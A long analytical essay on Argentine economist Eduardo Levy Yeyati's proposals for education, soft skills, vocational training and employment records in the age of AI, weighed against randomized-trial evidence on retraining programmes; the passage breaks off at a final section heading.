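# Eduardo Levy Yeyati on retraining, education and skills policy for the AI era

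## Levy Yeyati's work on automation and skills

Eduardo Levy Yeyati is an Argentine economist and a professor at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires. Most of his academic work is in macroeconomics, on exchange rates, banking and public debt. Since the late 2010s he has also written about automation and what workers should learn as it spreads. His main proposal is that schools and training programmes should build skills that complement artificial intelligence (AI), meaning skills that AI makes more valuable instead of replacing. He particularly emphasises practical knowledge, including judgment, that people gain by doing a job and find hard to write down. He also wants schools to teach soft skills, such as communication, teamwork and reliability, that help in most jobs.

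Whether this would protect workers depends on how well training works, and for whom. Governments already run active labour market policies, public programmes that help people into work through training, wage subsidies, support for the self-employed and job-search help. Vocational training teaches the technical skills of a particular occupation, mainly for salaried work. Retraining has the harder aim of moving workers whose jobs have been automated into a different kind of work. A course that gets a school-leaver into a first job may do little for a 45-year-old clerk whose occupation is shrinking.

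### From central banking to labour policy

According to his CV on the website of Brookings, a Washington research institute, Levy Yeyati earned a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 1996 and worked at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) until 1999. In 2002, during Argentina's currency crisis, he was chief economist of the central bank. He later held posts at the World Bank and Barclays Capital. He entered government in 2016 as a senior adviser to the chief of cabinet, leading the team that drafted President Mauricio Macri's four-year plan, and in 2017–2018 he ran Argentina 2030, a strategic planning programme in the president's office. His Brookings profile page dates Argentina 2030 to 2016–2017, perhaps because it combines the two government posts. He had left by May 2018, when Wakeman (2018) called him the programme's former director in a report on a book launch.

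Levy Yeyati was the founding dean of Di Tella's School of Government from 2017 to 2023. He founded the Center for Evidence-Based Policy (CEPE) there in 2017 and is still its faculty director.

Levy Yeyati was a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings in 2010–2013 and again in 2019–2022. He returned as a senior fellow on 21 November 2024, according to a repost of *Opening paths to good jobs*, the interview with which Brookings welcomed him back. He led Workforce of the Future, an initiative on how people in low-wage work can reach better jobs, and was still leading it in May 2025, according to the Georgetown Americas Institute's *Beyond Displacement* (2025). By April 2026 Brookings again listed him as nonresident, and his profile page still did in July. The Inter-American Development Bank's Productivity, Trade and Innovation Sector also issued a paper of his that April, *Too Fast to Adjust*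 (2026), but the bank's catalogue entry lists no post for him there.

### What the School and CEPE contributed

In a 2018 leaflet, CEPE Di Tella said it aimed to improve public policy by supplying and rigorously evaluating evidence. Its programme on the future of work had three parts: a map of Argentine employment, a chart of how occupations relate to one another, and an analysis of which active labour market policies work and why. Levy Yeyati and Martín Montané, who coordinated the centre's data laboratory, wrote a study on each of these subjects. The study on occupations, listed under 2020 in IDEAS, a catalogue of economics papers, uses workers' job changes to estimate how specific their skills are to an occupation or industry.

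The retraining research also first came out in the School's working-paper series. In *What works for Active Labor Market Policies?*, Levy Yeyati, Montané and Sartorio (2019) reviewed 102 randomized trials, which assign people by chance to a programme or a comparison group so that researchers can credit later differences to the programme. Levy Yeyati, Montané and colleagues (2025) published the journal version, with Alfonso Gauna as a fourth author.

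The series also includes the paper that the development bank issued, in which Levy Yeyati models adoption speed alongside retraining capacity. Adoption speed is how quickly an economy reaches a given final level of automation, and retraining capacity is the rate at which a country's institutions move displaced workers into new work. When adoption speed exceeds retraining capacity, the result is permanent exit, in which people give up on finding new work and leave the labour force for good.

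CEPE's own work on Argentine training is descriptive. The city of Buenos Aires funded a 2019 project on a work-oriented track for secondary schools. *Avances y desafíos de la escuela secundaria con formación laboral en Argentina* (Levy Yeyati, Briasco and colleagues, 2019) surveys schemes that link secondary schools with employers, unions, government and civil society. *Educación para la inserción laboral* (Levy Yeyati, Briasco and colleagues, 2019) covers practice abroad. Such surveys can show which schemes exist and who takes part, but not whether pupils get better jobs because of them. The CEPE projects in Levy Yeyati's CV include no impact evaluation of an Argentine training or employment programme, so his evidence on whether retraining works comes mainly from the trials in the review.

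### The two books

Levy Yeyati's *Después del trabajo* ("After Work"), published in May 2018, examines how automation will affect Argentine employment and what the state should do about it. At the launch he predicted the end of the eight-hour day and argued that this need not reduce incomes. In a review of the book, Colabello (2019) describes a distinction between the stock of people already in the workforce and the flow of new entrants, which matters for everything Levy Yeyati later wrote on training. The book recommends short courses split between classroom and firm, but it treats retraining a worker of 40 as improbable, though not impossible. At the launch Levy Yeyati also said that school reform would come too late for most of the people who will be working over the next 25 years. These views are in tension, since the workers who most need retraining are the ones he thought least likely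 to manage it. On social protection he compared the American, German and Scandinavian systems and preferred the Scandinavian one, in which unions, firms and the state jointly pay for and run training open to every employee. Colabello's main criticism is that the book treats work mostly as a relation between employer and employee, which may itself be in decline.

*Automatizados* ("Automated") followed in 2024. The CV dates its publication to April, but the publisher's sheet gives 15 September. Its co-author, Darío Judzik, is a labour economist and executive dean of the School of Government. In it, Levy Yeyati and Judzik (2024) ask which human abilities machines cannot replace, what will happen to the quality of jobs, and how societies will share out work if it becomes scarce. In a talk that drew on the book, summarised in the Georgetown Americas Institute's *AI and the Future of Work in Latin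 America* (2025), Levy Yeyati responded to the common argument that new jobs will appear as old ones vanish. He argued that AI takes over a worker's function, not just a single task, so it will also take the new jobs unless they differ in kind from the old ones. This sets a demanding test for his own education policy, because training then helps only if it leads to work that AI cannot do, or does worse than a person. By late 2024 he expected the revised edition to be almost a new book because the field was moving so fast.

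### How the forecast changed

Economists who studied earlier waves of automation expected the middle of the labour market to suffer most. In *Latin American Cities and the Future of Work*, a column he wrote for *Americas Quarterly* while dean, Levy Yeyati explained why. Many middle-skilled jobs, in factories and in administration, consist of routine tasks that follow a definable procedure, which a program can copy. It was harder to automate professional work, which calls for persuasion, creativity or problem-solving, and much low-paid manual work, which calls for adapting to a situation or dealing with people. He already thought this account needed revising, because AI was reaching drivers and delivery workers and, to a lesser extent, physicians, accountants and programmers. But he still expected technology to widen the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers.

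Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, led Levy Yeyati to expect something closer to the reverse. In *Opening paths to good jobs*, he pointed to two forecasts. In 2016 the World Bank predicted that developing countries were the most exposed to having workers replaced by technology, and in 2024 the IMF concluded the opposite. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan research institute, reports the IMF's figures: AI will affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries. The shares differ because each group of countries has a different mix of jobs. The IMF expected about half of the affected jobs to suffer, while the other half might become more productive, so the figures are not forecasts of job losses, and a country with low exposure also stands to gain less.

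Levy Yeyati calls the new pattern a "Robin Hood effect", in which the most qualified workers lose ground to the less qualified. He considers it a mixed blessing. Pay may become more equal among workers, but the labour share, the part of a country's output that goes to workers, is likely to shrink. For example, if AI cut wages from 50 to 40 of every 100 pesos of output, workers as a group would lose a fifth of their share, even if the pay gaps among them narrowed.

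Later research supports the claim about exposure better than the claim about equality. *The Potential Distributive Impact of AI-driven Labor Changes in Latin America* (Ciaschi, Falcone and colleagues, 2025) uses household surveys from 14 countries and finds higher AI-related risk among women, the young, and more educated and formal workers. The differences by education and income flatten under measures that allow for complementarity. In the paper's simulations, job displacement moderately increases inequality and poverty when governments do nothing to offset the effects, which is not what one would expect from a Robin Hood effect.

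The World Bank has moved away from its 2016 position. In a study of 135 countries with the International Labour Organization, it found greater overall exposure in advanced economies. According to Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides*, the two institutions also warn that disruption may reach developing economies before the productivity gains do, partly because their digital infrastructure is weaker.

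Levy Yeyati did not entirely drop the older forecast. In the 2025 Georgetown talk he again described a hollowing out of routine, middle-skilled work in manufacturing, call centres and back offices. His position is best read as adding professionals to the workers at risk, alongside clerks and machine operators. This makes a large difference to training policy, because more years of conventional schooling would be a reasonable defence if only routine work were at risk, and he no longer thinks they are.

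### Why he wants to preserve jobs

Levy Yeyati expects fewer paid hours of work and, if education adapts, better jobs for those who have them. He argues against governments letting employment shrink and supporting people in some other way, because wages are households' main source of income and societies need to preserve it until they find another sustainable one. He had already considered universal income as an alternative in *Después del trabajo*, which has a chapter on the policy, its cost to the state and its possible effect on people's willingness to work.

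The argument places no value on work for its own sake, and it would be much weaker in a country that could finance a generous universal income. It also explains why Levy Yeyati objects to only some automation. He warns of a "Turing trap", by which he means the temptation to adopt inferior technology that cuts costs without raising productivity. Such automation takes away wages without adding any output to redistribute.

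### Argentina as a hard case

Informality (work outside labour registration and social insurance) is common in Argentina and across Latin America. Levy Yeyati and Montané (2019), in *El mapa del trabajo argentino 2019*, measured it with the national household survey, which covers the urban population, about two-thirds of the country. Almost 43% of the people who had or wanted a job were in difficulty: a little over 9% were unemployed, 19% were employees without pension contributions, and 15% were self-employed and had not finished secondary school.

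The trend was also discouraging. The share of private-sector employees in registered jobs rose from under 50% in 2003 to 60% in 2008, but had reached only 62.2% by 2018. From the end of 2015, new employment came mainly from independent work, while formal private employment shrank. Few of the self-employed resemble the entrepreneurs described in public debate. In every region except the city of Buenos Aires, they have less education than the average worker. Training courses don't create formal jobs, and these figures suggest that many graduates of even a good course would have struggled to find one.

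The share of city dwellers aged 25 to 44 with at least a secondary diploma rose from 54% in 2003 to 68.3% in 2018, but the extra pay that comes with more education fell over the same years. Colabello, drawing on the book, points to poor teaching quality and high dropout rates. About 23% of young Argentines were neither studying nor working, against 13% in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Levy Yeyati and Montané trace most of that gap to young women, many of whom look after children or other relatives at home without pay. For them, the obstacle may be childcare more than skill. A diploma is associated with better work, but unevenly. According to Notife's *Cifras que preocupan*, 48% of men aged 25 to 29 who had finished secondary school held a good-quality job in 2021, compared with only 16% of women.

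All these figures predate the spread of generative AI, which could affect informality in opposing ways. Some informal occupations are hard to automate, which Levy Yeyati accepts may shelter them for a time. But workers who lose a formal job and fall back on informal work often have no access to retraining or unemployment benefits. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models economies with a formal and an informal sector, points to the same gap, since unemployment insurance covers only formal workers and may miss the people whom AI hurts most. Argentina, like rich countries, has to prepare its workers for a change in the demand for skills, but it also has to bring into formal work a large group that was outside it before AI arrived.

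## What he would teach: schools, soft skills and practical experience

Levy Yeyati's education proposals range from the secondary-school curriculum to a public record of each person's working life. Most of them rest on the claim that AI absorbs written knowledge but not practical knowledge. He therefore argues that teaching should pass on less information and give students more practice.

### Documented and practical knowledge

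He made the case most fully in December 2024, in Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)*. He describes generative AI as a large predictive system built from past documents and data, so it can reproduce what a manual or database contains. It cannot take in what an experienced practitioner knows but struggles to explain, because nobody has put that knowledge into words. Until someone does, the work requires both the practitioner and the software.

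His evidence is indirect. The review of 102 trials produced 668 estimates of employment programmes' effects, which varied widely. Differences in the programmes' design and setting explained only about 30% of the variation. Levy Yeyati suggests that the other 70% partly reflects the know-how of the people who ran the programmes. It may, but as he acknowledges, it also includes measurement error and everything the researchers had no data on. The figure doesn't show how much is due to know-how. He also quotes ChatGPT's statement that it could not acquire practical knowledge as a person does, but this adds no evidence, because a chatbot's account of itself draws on what people have written about chatbots.

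The AI agents of late 2026 weaken the argument further. Levy Yeyati was describing a model that learns from documents, but a coding agent also writes programs, runs them, reads the errors and tries again. Developers train such systems by trial and error on tasks whose results a computer can check, which is a form of practice. The lack of quick, reliable feedback now limits AI more than the lack of a written account. A nurse who calms a frightened patient gets feedback that is ambiguous and mostly unrecorded, so Levy Yeyati's argument still holds up fairly well for that kind of work, but much less well for programming, where experience used to be worth a great deal.

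Levy Yeyati allowed for some of this. His title includes the words "for now", and he wrote that people might one day turn intuition into training data. But a curriculum has to stay useful for longer than a forecast about software, because a child who starts secondary school in 2026 may still be working in the 2070s.

### Schools and soft skills

In the December 2024 article, Levy Yeyati questions "content-intensive" education, in which students mainly absorb information. He wants them to build expertise through action instead, and to learn to work with AI as they do so. He does not say which subjects should shrink or how schools should assess practical judgment. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), from the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), is more concrete and recommends apprenticeships, mentoring and supervised work experience. It is also more cautious, since it proposes a marginal shift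 toward practical experience that would not replace formal education. The bank's post follows Levy Yeyati's reasoning so closely that it mostly restates his view and does little to test it.

In La Voz de San Justo's *El fin del trabajo, tal como lo conocemos, es posible y probable*, an interview about *Automatizados*, he said that machines were replacing sophisticated intellectual abilities as well as routine tasks, which makes soft skills such as empathy and dealing with people relatively more valuable. He expected employers to look for teamwork, communication, the ability to manage conflict and, above all, people who can act as intermediaries between a technology and its users, as a doctor might by using AI to diagnose better while giving patients personal attention. He also predicted that software developers would survive better than programmers. In the book, he and Judzik describe a worker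 who was first muscle, then routine, then brain, and who must now become heart, though they add that this advantage may be temporary.

Creativity is a weaker part of the case, because Levy Yeyati makes two claims about it that need different evidence. First, he argues that AI can recombine old patterns but inspiration remains human. Second, he expects people to pay more for things made by humans, as they do for an original painting over a perfect copy. He calls this extra value "aura", a term he borrows from the philosopher Walter Benjamin. The second claim could hold even if machines became better artists than people. But it is a weak basis for a school curriculum, because it depends on customers with money to spare, and Levy Yeyati expects paid hours and labour's share of income to fall.

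At a Georgetown Americas Institute event in May 2025, Levy Yeyati and Marcelo Cabrol of IDB Lab agreed that schools and universities should teach digital skills alongside soft ones. Michael Lokshin, an economist at the World Bank, disagrees about the digital skills. In *It was never the keyboard* (2026), he argues that training people to write instructions for AI loses its value within months, because each new model understands ordinary language better. He thinks knowledge of a field lasts, and it lets a person ask useful questions and judge the answers. He cites a randomized trial that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business mentor. Revenue rose by 15% among owners who had been doing well and fell by 8% among those who had been struggling.

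Lokshin's argument partly supports Levy Yeyati's, since both hold that such knowledge accumulates through years of practice. But it also exposes a risk in cutting back on content. Lokshin's planetary scientist asks good questions because she has a mental map of her field, and much of such a map comes from books. Many Argentine pupils lack the more basic ability to understand what they read. In Americas Quarterly's *Teach Your Children*, written during the school closures of 2021, Levy Yeyati identified poor reading comprehension as a key reason why so many drop out early in secondary school. Pupils who cannot follow a written text will also struggle with practical training and with checking an AI system's answers.

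### An experiment on AI and schooling

The School of Government's working-paper series includes a direct test of what education is worth when people can use AI, though Levy Yeyati did not co-write it. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 for an online experiment in late 2025. The less educated group of 520 had finished secondary school but had either not started a degree or completed less than half of one. The other 654 had completed more than half of a university or other post-secondary course.

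Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or a home appliances store. They studied a report containing text, a table and a figure, answered three questions about what had gone wrong, and proposed a solution. Some participants, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model. Content counted for two-thirds of the score and writing for one-third. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI.

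The table gives average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. Zero is the average score of less educated participants who worked without AI.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Task with AI | 1.242 | 1.381 | 0.139 |
| Follow-up, after a task without AI | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Follow-up, after a task with AI | 0.171 | 0.371 | 0.200 |

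AI closed three-quarters of the gap between less and more educated participants, and the remaining 0.139 was too small for the researchers to rule out chance. Less educated people with the assistant far outscored more educated people without it. In the follow-up, less educated participants who had used AI did slightly better than those who had not, so the assistant seems to have helped them understand the problem a little. But their skills still lagged behind those of more educated AI users, who scored 0.200 higher, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain.

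This fits the "Robin Hood effect", at least for a single task, but it raises a problem for the curriculum Levy Yeyati recommends. Cruces and colleagues designed the task to require reasoning and creative problem-solving, which are close to what he wants schools to teach, and AI supplied a good deal of both. Of the people who used the assistant, 64% pasted its text in full into their answers. More educated users were more likely to guide its reasoning and to mix its text with their own. This may explain some of the remaining gap, and it suggests that general education still helps people use AI well.

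The task required no knowledge of a particular firm or industry, so the experiment could not show whether AI replaces practical knowledge. A study of 5,172 customer-support agents, which the paper cites, offers more relevant evidence. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30–34%, while the most experienced gained little. Plausibly, the assistant could pass on some of what veterans had learned on the job because support conversations leave a written record. Practical knowledge may not stay undocumented for long in work that leaves such a record.

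### Vocational training, led by cities

Levy Yeyati wants training with closer links to employers for people who leave school early or whose jobs are at risk. In his Americas Quarterly column on cities, he proposed dual education, which divides a student's time between classroom and workplace, for young people who drop out without a diploma. He also proposed vocational training for workers exposed to automation and shorter university degrees that keep up better with changing demand.

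He gave cities the leading role because national policies cannot handle the varied labour markets of large, decentralised countries. A city government would bring employers and public bodies together and steer training towards care, education, tourism and the creative industries. He chose these sectors because they depend on creativity or on what he calls social intelligence, the ability to deal with people.

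Care and teaching are sensible choices if a lack of feedback limits AI, since their results are slow to appear and hard to measure. But a job can be safe from automation and still pay badly. Training more carers does not give families or governments more money to employ them, and wages could fall if many displaced office workers moved into the sector. Another question is who would take the jobs. In the interview with La Voz de San Justo, Levy Yeyati noted that women do most of the work in care and teaching. He and Judzik leave open whether this reflects aptitude or a cultural pattern that could change once men lose their jobs.

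Levy Yeyati wants vocational training in Argentina to begin in secondary school. In 2019, he and his team compared technical education in Germany, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, South Korea and Spain, and looked for similar efforts in Argentina. They found work placements and productive projects that aim to reduce dropout and introduce pupils to working life, as well as "re-entry schools", which take back people who have left school and offer them vocational courses.

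For *Educar mirando al futuro* (2020), Levy Yeyati, Giarrizzo and colleagues surveyed 453 students in the last three years of general secondary school in the city of Buenos Aires. Experts agreed that the curriculum had to change to hold students' interest, but not on how. Levy Yeyati and colleagues described the existing schemes as isolated cases outside any general policy with a reasoned design and a plan for evaluation.

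Levy Yeyati has repeated the recommendation for years. At the 55th colloquium of IDEA, an Argentine business association, he said that the country had too many diagnoses and too little action, according to El Cronista. He called for a vocational training policy and warned against subsidising jobs that were about to disappear. He added that job exchanges could help but would not solve the problem. In 2021, after Argentine schools had lost at least 185 days of classes, he proposed vocational training as a way to bring back pupils who had dropped out during the pandemic. More recently, he told El Cronista that politicians were debating labour reform without discussing training. He also said that many informal and independent workers could not do the work that was in demand, and that people told to work with AI need more training than Argentina provides.

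### Lifelong learning and employment records

Levy Yeyati says less about lifelong learning than about schools. He considers the ability to learn and adapt fundamental, because people will change jobs more often and the tasks within jobs will change too. Shorter degrees would suit such careers if adults could return to study later. But he gives little guidance on how much training adults should receive, or how often. His preference for the Scandinavian model is still the clearest indication of who he thinks should pay.

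His plan for employment records is much more detailed. In *Employment records*, published by Brookings in June 2025, he argued that governments carefully record degrees and licences but not what people do at work. His example is a Detroit car worker who moves into logistics after his plant automates. The worker learns inventory management and customer service on the job but has no verified record of either. With good records, the worker could prove his experience to an employer, researchers could study thousands of similar moves to see which succeed, and training colleges could see whether their graduates advance.

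Levy Yeyati, Camisassa and Seyal developed the idea in November 2025 in *What works for employment records*, a Brookings report on systems in other countries. A full record would show who did what, for whom, where, for how long and with what outcome. American states mostly rely on unemployment-insurance data, which often omit a worker's occupation and hours and arrive six to nine months late. Without data on hours, an evaluator cannot tell whether a training course led to a stable full-time job or a precarious part-time one. Germany, by contrast, combines five administrative sources into daily employment histories. Levy Yeyati thinks workers should own their records and decide who sees them, while policy analysts use anonymised data.

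Argentina would need a system that reaches people outside formal employment. India's e-SHRAM platform has registered over 300 million informal workers and links them to job opportunities, training and social protection. But a Brazilian scheme to formalise self-employment also let employers cut costs by classing their employees as contractors.

Records would be more useful for evaluating training than for certifying practical knowledge. An entry might show that someone coordinated a warehouse for four years, but not how well they handled a crisis. Practical knowledge is, by Levy Yeyati's definition, hard to document. Employers would still have to treat time in a job as a rough sign of ability, as they already do with degrees.

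### The shortage of first jobs

People usually gain practical knowledge in their first jobs. Junior staff do the simpler work, and in return they watch experienced colleagues and learn from their own mistakes. AI can now do much of this simpler work. A senior employee with a good AI assistant may not need a junior, and the firm saves a wage. The firm has little reason to worry about losing a future expert, who might have left for a competitor anyway. Levy Yeyati warned in 2024 that letting AI take over hands-on practice would deprive people of the experience that know-how depends on. He called this a negative externality, meaning a harm that falls on people other than those who make the decision.

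The IDB considers Latin America especially vulnerable. Over the past two decades, much of the growth in formal employment there came from customer service, back-office support and similar work, which gave people an accessible way into the labour market. Many of these jobs are now among the most exposed to generative AI. They also offered training that partly made up for weak schooling, so losing them would hurt the people whom schools had served worst.

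The best-known evidence that this has begun comes from the United States. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson found that, since 2022, employment growth among early-career workers in AI-exposed roles had lagged 13% behind that of their peers in less exposed fields. Employment among experienced workers in the same roles held steady or grew, according to *Learning by Doing* (2025), a post from the American Enterprise Institute. This is the pattern one would expect if AI replaces documented knowledge and complements experience.

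Other causes would produce much the same pattern. US interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Firms that want fewer staff often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, so beginners suffer first even if AI plays no part. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, so it cannot explain any decline that started earlier that year.

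Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* concludes that US federal sources cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the labour market. Surveys often record only whether firms use AI, and nobody can connect the answers to what happened to the firms' workers. Better employment records would help, especially if researchers could link them to data on which firms adopted AI and when.

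Pay data could also test Levy Yeyati's case for reorganising education around practice. The IDB expects experience to become more valuable relative to formal education in the occupations most exposed to AI. It also expects experience to start counting for more than credentials earlier in the careers of recent generations. If experienced workers in exposed occupations gained no such pay advantage, his case would be much weaker.

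The shortage of first jobs also makes his proposals harder to carry out. A dual course needs a firm that will take the trainee, and AI gives firms less reason to do so. The IDB favours "finishing schools", programmes short of a full degree in which companies and governments jointly design training around real tasks. It also suggests subsidies for early-career experience, because young workers produce little at first but benefit others as they learn. Argentina would then have to find public money for training that employers used to provide routinely.

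## What randomized trials show about retraining

Whether that money would be well spent depends on how much training changes people's prospects. Levy Yeyati and colleagues reviewed randomized trials, using 668 estimates of effects on employment or earnings from 73 studies of 102 programmes. Their 2019 working paper had 652 estimates, and its main results were almost identical.

### How the review classified programmes

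Levy Yeyati and colleagues think the question "does training work?" is too vague to answer. The economist Lant Pritchett and his co-authors, whose comparison they borrow, liken such questions to asking whether swallowing chemical compounds improves health. Some compounds are poison and others are penicillin, and the dose and the patient matter too. Health workers can follow much the same protocol for a vaccination campaign anywhere, while training involves far more choices, and two courses with the same name may have little in common.

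They therefore sorted each programme into one of four types by its main purpose. A wage subsidy with formal training, for example, counted as vocational training. They recorded what each programme offered, such as technical skills, soft skills, work experience, mentoring, cash payments or loans. They also recorded its length and cost, whether it was a pilot, whether it targeted a particular industry or occupation, and whether firms or charities helped design, finance or run it. For context, they noted the state of the economy that year and the participants' age, sex and schooling. The studies contained little information on how governments chose training providers or whether governments paid them by results, so they could not test either.

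### Average effects

Of the 668 estimates, 214 were positive and statistically significant at the 5% level, 431 were not significant, and 23 were negative and significant. If no programme had any effect, chance would produce about 17 significant estimates in each direction. There are far too many positive results to be luck, but not many more negative ones than chance would produce. A non-significant estimate does not show that a programme failed, because many trials are too small to detect a modest gain.

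The table gives median gains relative to the comparison group.

| Type of programme | Programmes | Earnings | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational training | 46 | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Support for the self-employed | 24 | 16.5% | about 11% |
| Wage subsidies and public works | 10 | 16.7% | about 11% |
| Job-search help | 22 | near zero | 2.6% |

These figures measure the effect of offering a place, whether or not the person took it up, so the effect on people who attended is probably larger. On the other hand, the review acknowledges that funders may prefer to run trials of programmes they expect to succeed.

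Only 51 programmes reported their costs, and only 22 carried out a full cost-benefit analysis. The median cost per participant was $277 for job-search help and between $1,518 and $1,744 for every other type, in 2010 dollars adjusted for differences in local prices.

Wage subsidies look the most cost-effective, but the sample includes only seven of them, plus three public works schemes, and all the cost data for subsidies come from five programmes. A subsidy also pays an employer to hire someone without necessarily teaching that person anything, so the gain may end when the subsidy does. Levy Yeyati himself warns against subsidising jobs that are about to disappear.

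### What goes with success in vocational training

Levy Yeyati and colleagues used two statistical models to find out which programme features matter. Both start from the equation *b = Xα + μ*, where *b* is a programme's estimated effect, *X* is the list of its recorded features, *α* is the average contribution of each feature, and *μ* is everything else, including sampling error.

The first model replaces *b* with a score of 1 if the estimate is positive and significant, and 0 otherwise. Its coefficients show how much each feature changes the chance of scoring 1. Scoring estimates this way lets the model use all 668 of them, but a large trial can score 1 even if its effect is tiny. The second model uses the size of the effect and allows for variation between programmes that the recorded features do not explain. It needs more detailed data, which only 404 of the estimates have.

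These results cover vocational training only. The first two columns of figures show the percentage-point change in the chance of a significant gain, under a strict and a looser test of significance. The last column shows the change in effect size as a percentage of the comparison group's average. An asterisk marks coefficients that are themselves significant at the 5% level.

| Feature | Chance of a gain (5% test) | Chance of a gain (10% test) | Size of effect |
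|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than a year | +33* | +21* | +34* |
| A year or less | +9 | −12 | +20* |
| Payments to trainees | +18 | +26* | +6 |
| Mentoring or follow-up | +7 | +25* | −5 |
| Target industry | +18 | +29* | −9 |
| Soft-skills module | −6 | −8 | −3 |
| Each extra point of GDP growth | +3* | +4* | 0 |
| Each extra point of unemployment | −3* | −2 | −3* |

The review's abstract lists length, payments, mentoring and a target industry as "key features", but only length is consistently significant in both models. Payments are associated with better results in both, but the association with the size of the effect is not significant. Mentoring is significant in both models when they combine vocational training with support for the self-employed, but not when they cover vocational training alone. The estimate for targeting an industry changes sign between the models. Levy Yeyati and colleagues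 suggest that this may be because the second model uses fewer estimates.

The advantage of long courses over short ones is smaller than it looks in the table, because both length rows use programmes that did not report their length as the comparison group. The average vocational programme lasted only 5.4 months. More importantly, the trials randomized who entered a programme, not the programme's features, so the advantage of long courses may partly reflect bigger budgets, better teachers or more committed students.

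Other reviews offer clearer evidence against very short courses than for very long ones. Escudero, Kluve and colleagues (2017), in *Active labour market programmes in Latin America and the Caribbean*, found that programmes of four months or less were significantly less likely to succeed. Hanson (2026), in *Workforce Development for the Developing World*, judges that the three- to six-month courses governments commonly fund tend to fail. But Busso, Cristia and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining*, looked separately at courses of more than 480 hours and could not rule out zero effect, partly because there were so few of them.

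A labelling error in the journal article could mislead readers about how the types of programme compare. In the first model for the whole sample, vocational training and support for the self-employed are each 20 percentage points ahead of job-search help, and wage subsidies are 58 points ahead. The table labels the figures in brackets beside these results as p-values, including 0.07 for training and 0.13 for subsidies, which would make neither result significant at the 5% level. But the figures are almost certainly standard errors, because the 95% confidence interval for training runs from 5 to 34 points, about what a standard error of 7 points would produce. If so, all three differences are significant.

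### Soft skills, work experience and employers

The trials give little support to the soft-skills lessons that Levy Yeyati recommends. Nearly half the vocational programmes included such lessons, but they did not do significantly better than the rest in either model. Using a partly different set of studies, Busso and colleagues found that courses in soft skills alone had no detectable effect, and that adding soft skills to technical training made almost no difference.

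Hanson, by contrast, lists soft skills among the features that effective programmes tend to include. Both findings can be true, since a feature common in good programmes may be just as common in poor ones. The trials also don't show that soft skills are worthless at work. They tested short modules, mostly for young adults. A school that built teamwork into years of lessons might achieve more, but these trials can't show whether it would.

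The trials test his argument for practical experience less directly. The review recorded whether each programme offered work experience, and 47% of the vocational ones did, but its published models don't estimate how much this added. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in trials, summarised 28 of them in *Vocational and skills training programs to improve labor market outcomes*. The summary recommends practical work experience but calls the overall evidence mixed. Busso and colleagues found slightly larger gains when an internship accompanied classroom teaching, but the difference could have been due to chance.

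*Job Training and Job Search Assistance Policies in Developing Countries* (Carranza and McKenzie, 2023) describes a trial in Uganda that compared apprenticeships in firms with six months of vocational training. Apprentices did better at first, but their advantage faded, which the trial's researchers attributed to the lack of a certificate. The vocational trainees' gains lasted, and over three years they were 9 percentage points more likely to have a job than people in the comparison group and earned 25% more. The trial is some of the best support for the employment records Levy Yeyati proposes, because it suggests that experience is worth less to a worker who cannot prove it to the next employer.

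Levy Yeyati also wants employers to help design training. The review found no consistent benefit from involving firms or charities, but they took part in 89% of the vocational programmes, which left too few others for a good comparison. Busso and colleagues found larger employment gains where private institutions provided the training. In Türkiye, however, privately run courses had better results than government-run ones at first, but the difference disappeared within three years.

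### Few of the trainees were displaced workers

The average age of participants across the programmes was 27.7, and 23 programmes accepted nobody over 29. Many of these trainees were looking for a first steady job. Displaced mid-career workers are more likely to have a family to support, a higher previous wage and skills that employers no longer want. Levy Yeyati doubted in *Después del trabajo* that workers of 40 could retrain, and the trials he later reviewed cannot show whether he was right.

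The age results are also inconsistent. Across all programme types, estimates for people over 24 were less likely to be positive and significant, but for vocational training alone, the effect in the second model was slightly larger for this group. In any case, splitting participants at age 24 shows little about people in mid-career.

Schooling may matter more. In most versions of the second model, people who had finished secondary school gained more than average. In the first model's full-sample results, estimates for people who had not finished were 26 percentage points less likely to show a statistically significant gain. Small subgroups may explain part of that gap, but it is still discouraging for Argentina, where many struggling workers left school early.

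Only 20 of the 102 programmes were in Latin America. Escudero and colleagues cover the region much better, with 296 estimates from 51 studies, including evaluations of ten Argentine programmes. They also accepted non-randomized studies that adjusted for differences between participants and non-participants. Programmes in the region were most likely to improve participants' chances of getting a formal job, which is encouraging where informal work is common. Women gained more than men, and young people more than people of prime working age. But about 88% of the estimates concerned disadvantaged or vulnerable people. Only 12% concerned recipients of unemployment insurance, the group most similar to workers who have lost a formal job to automation.

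Busso and colleagues tried to get closer to such workers by leaving out programmes solely for people under 25. Across the 40 programmes they analysed, training raised the chance of employment by 2.6 percentage points on average, but they found no statistically clear effect in Latin America. The sample is still an imperfect match, since only four programmes were specifically for older workers, and it includes a Dominican scheme for disadvantaged youth.

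Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that vocational training worked better when unemployment was low, and in their first model, success was also associated with economic growth. The published version of *Active Labour Market Programmes in Latin America and the Caribbean* also reports better results during expansions. But an earlier worldwide review by David Card and colleagues found that programmes were more likely to succeed in recessions. If the Latin American pattern holds, retraining would be least effective just after AI had put many people out of work.

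### Why McKenzie is more sceptical

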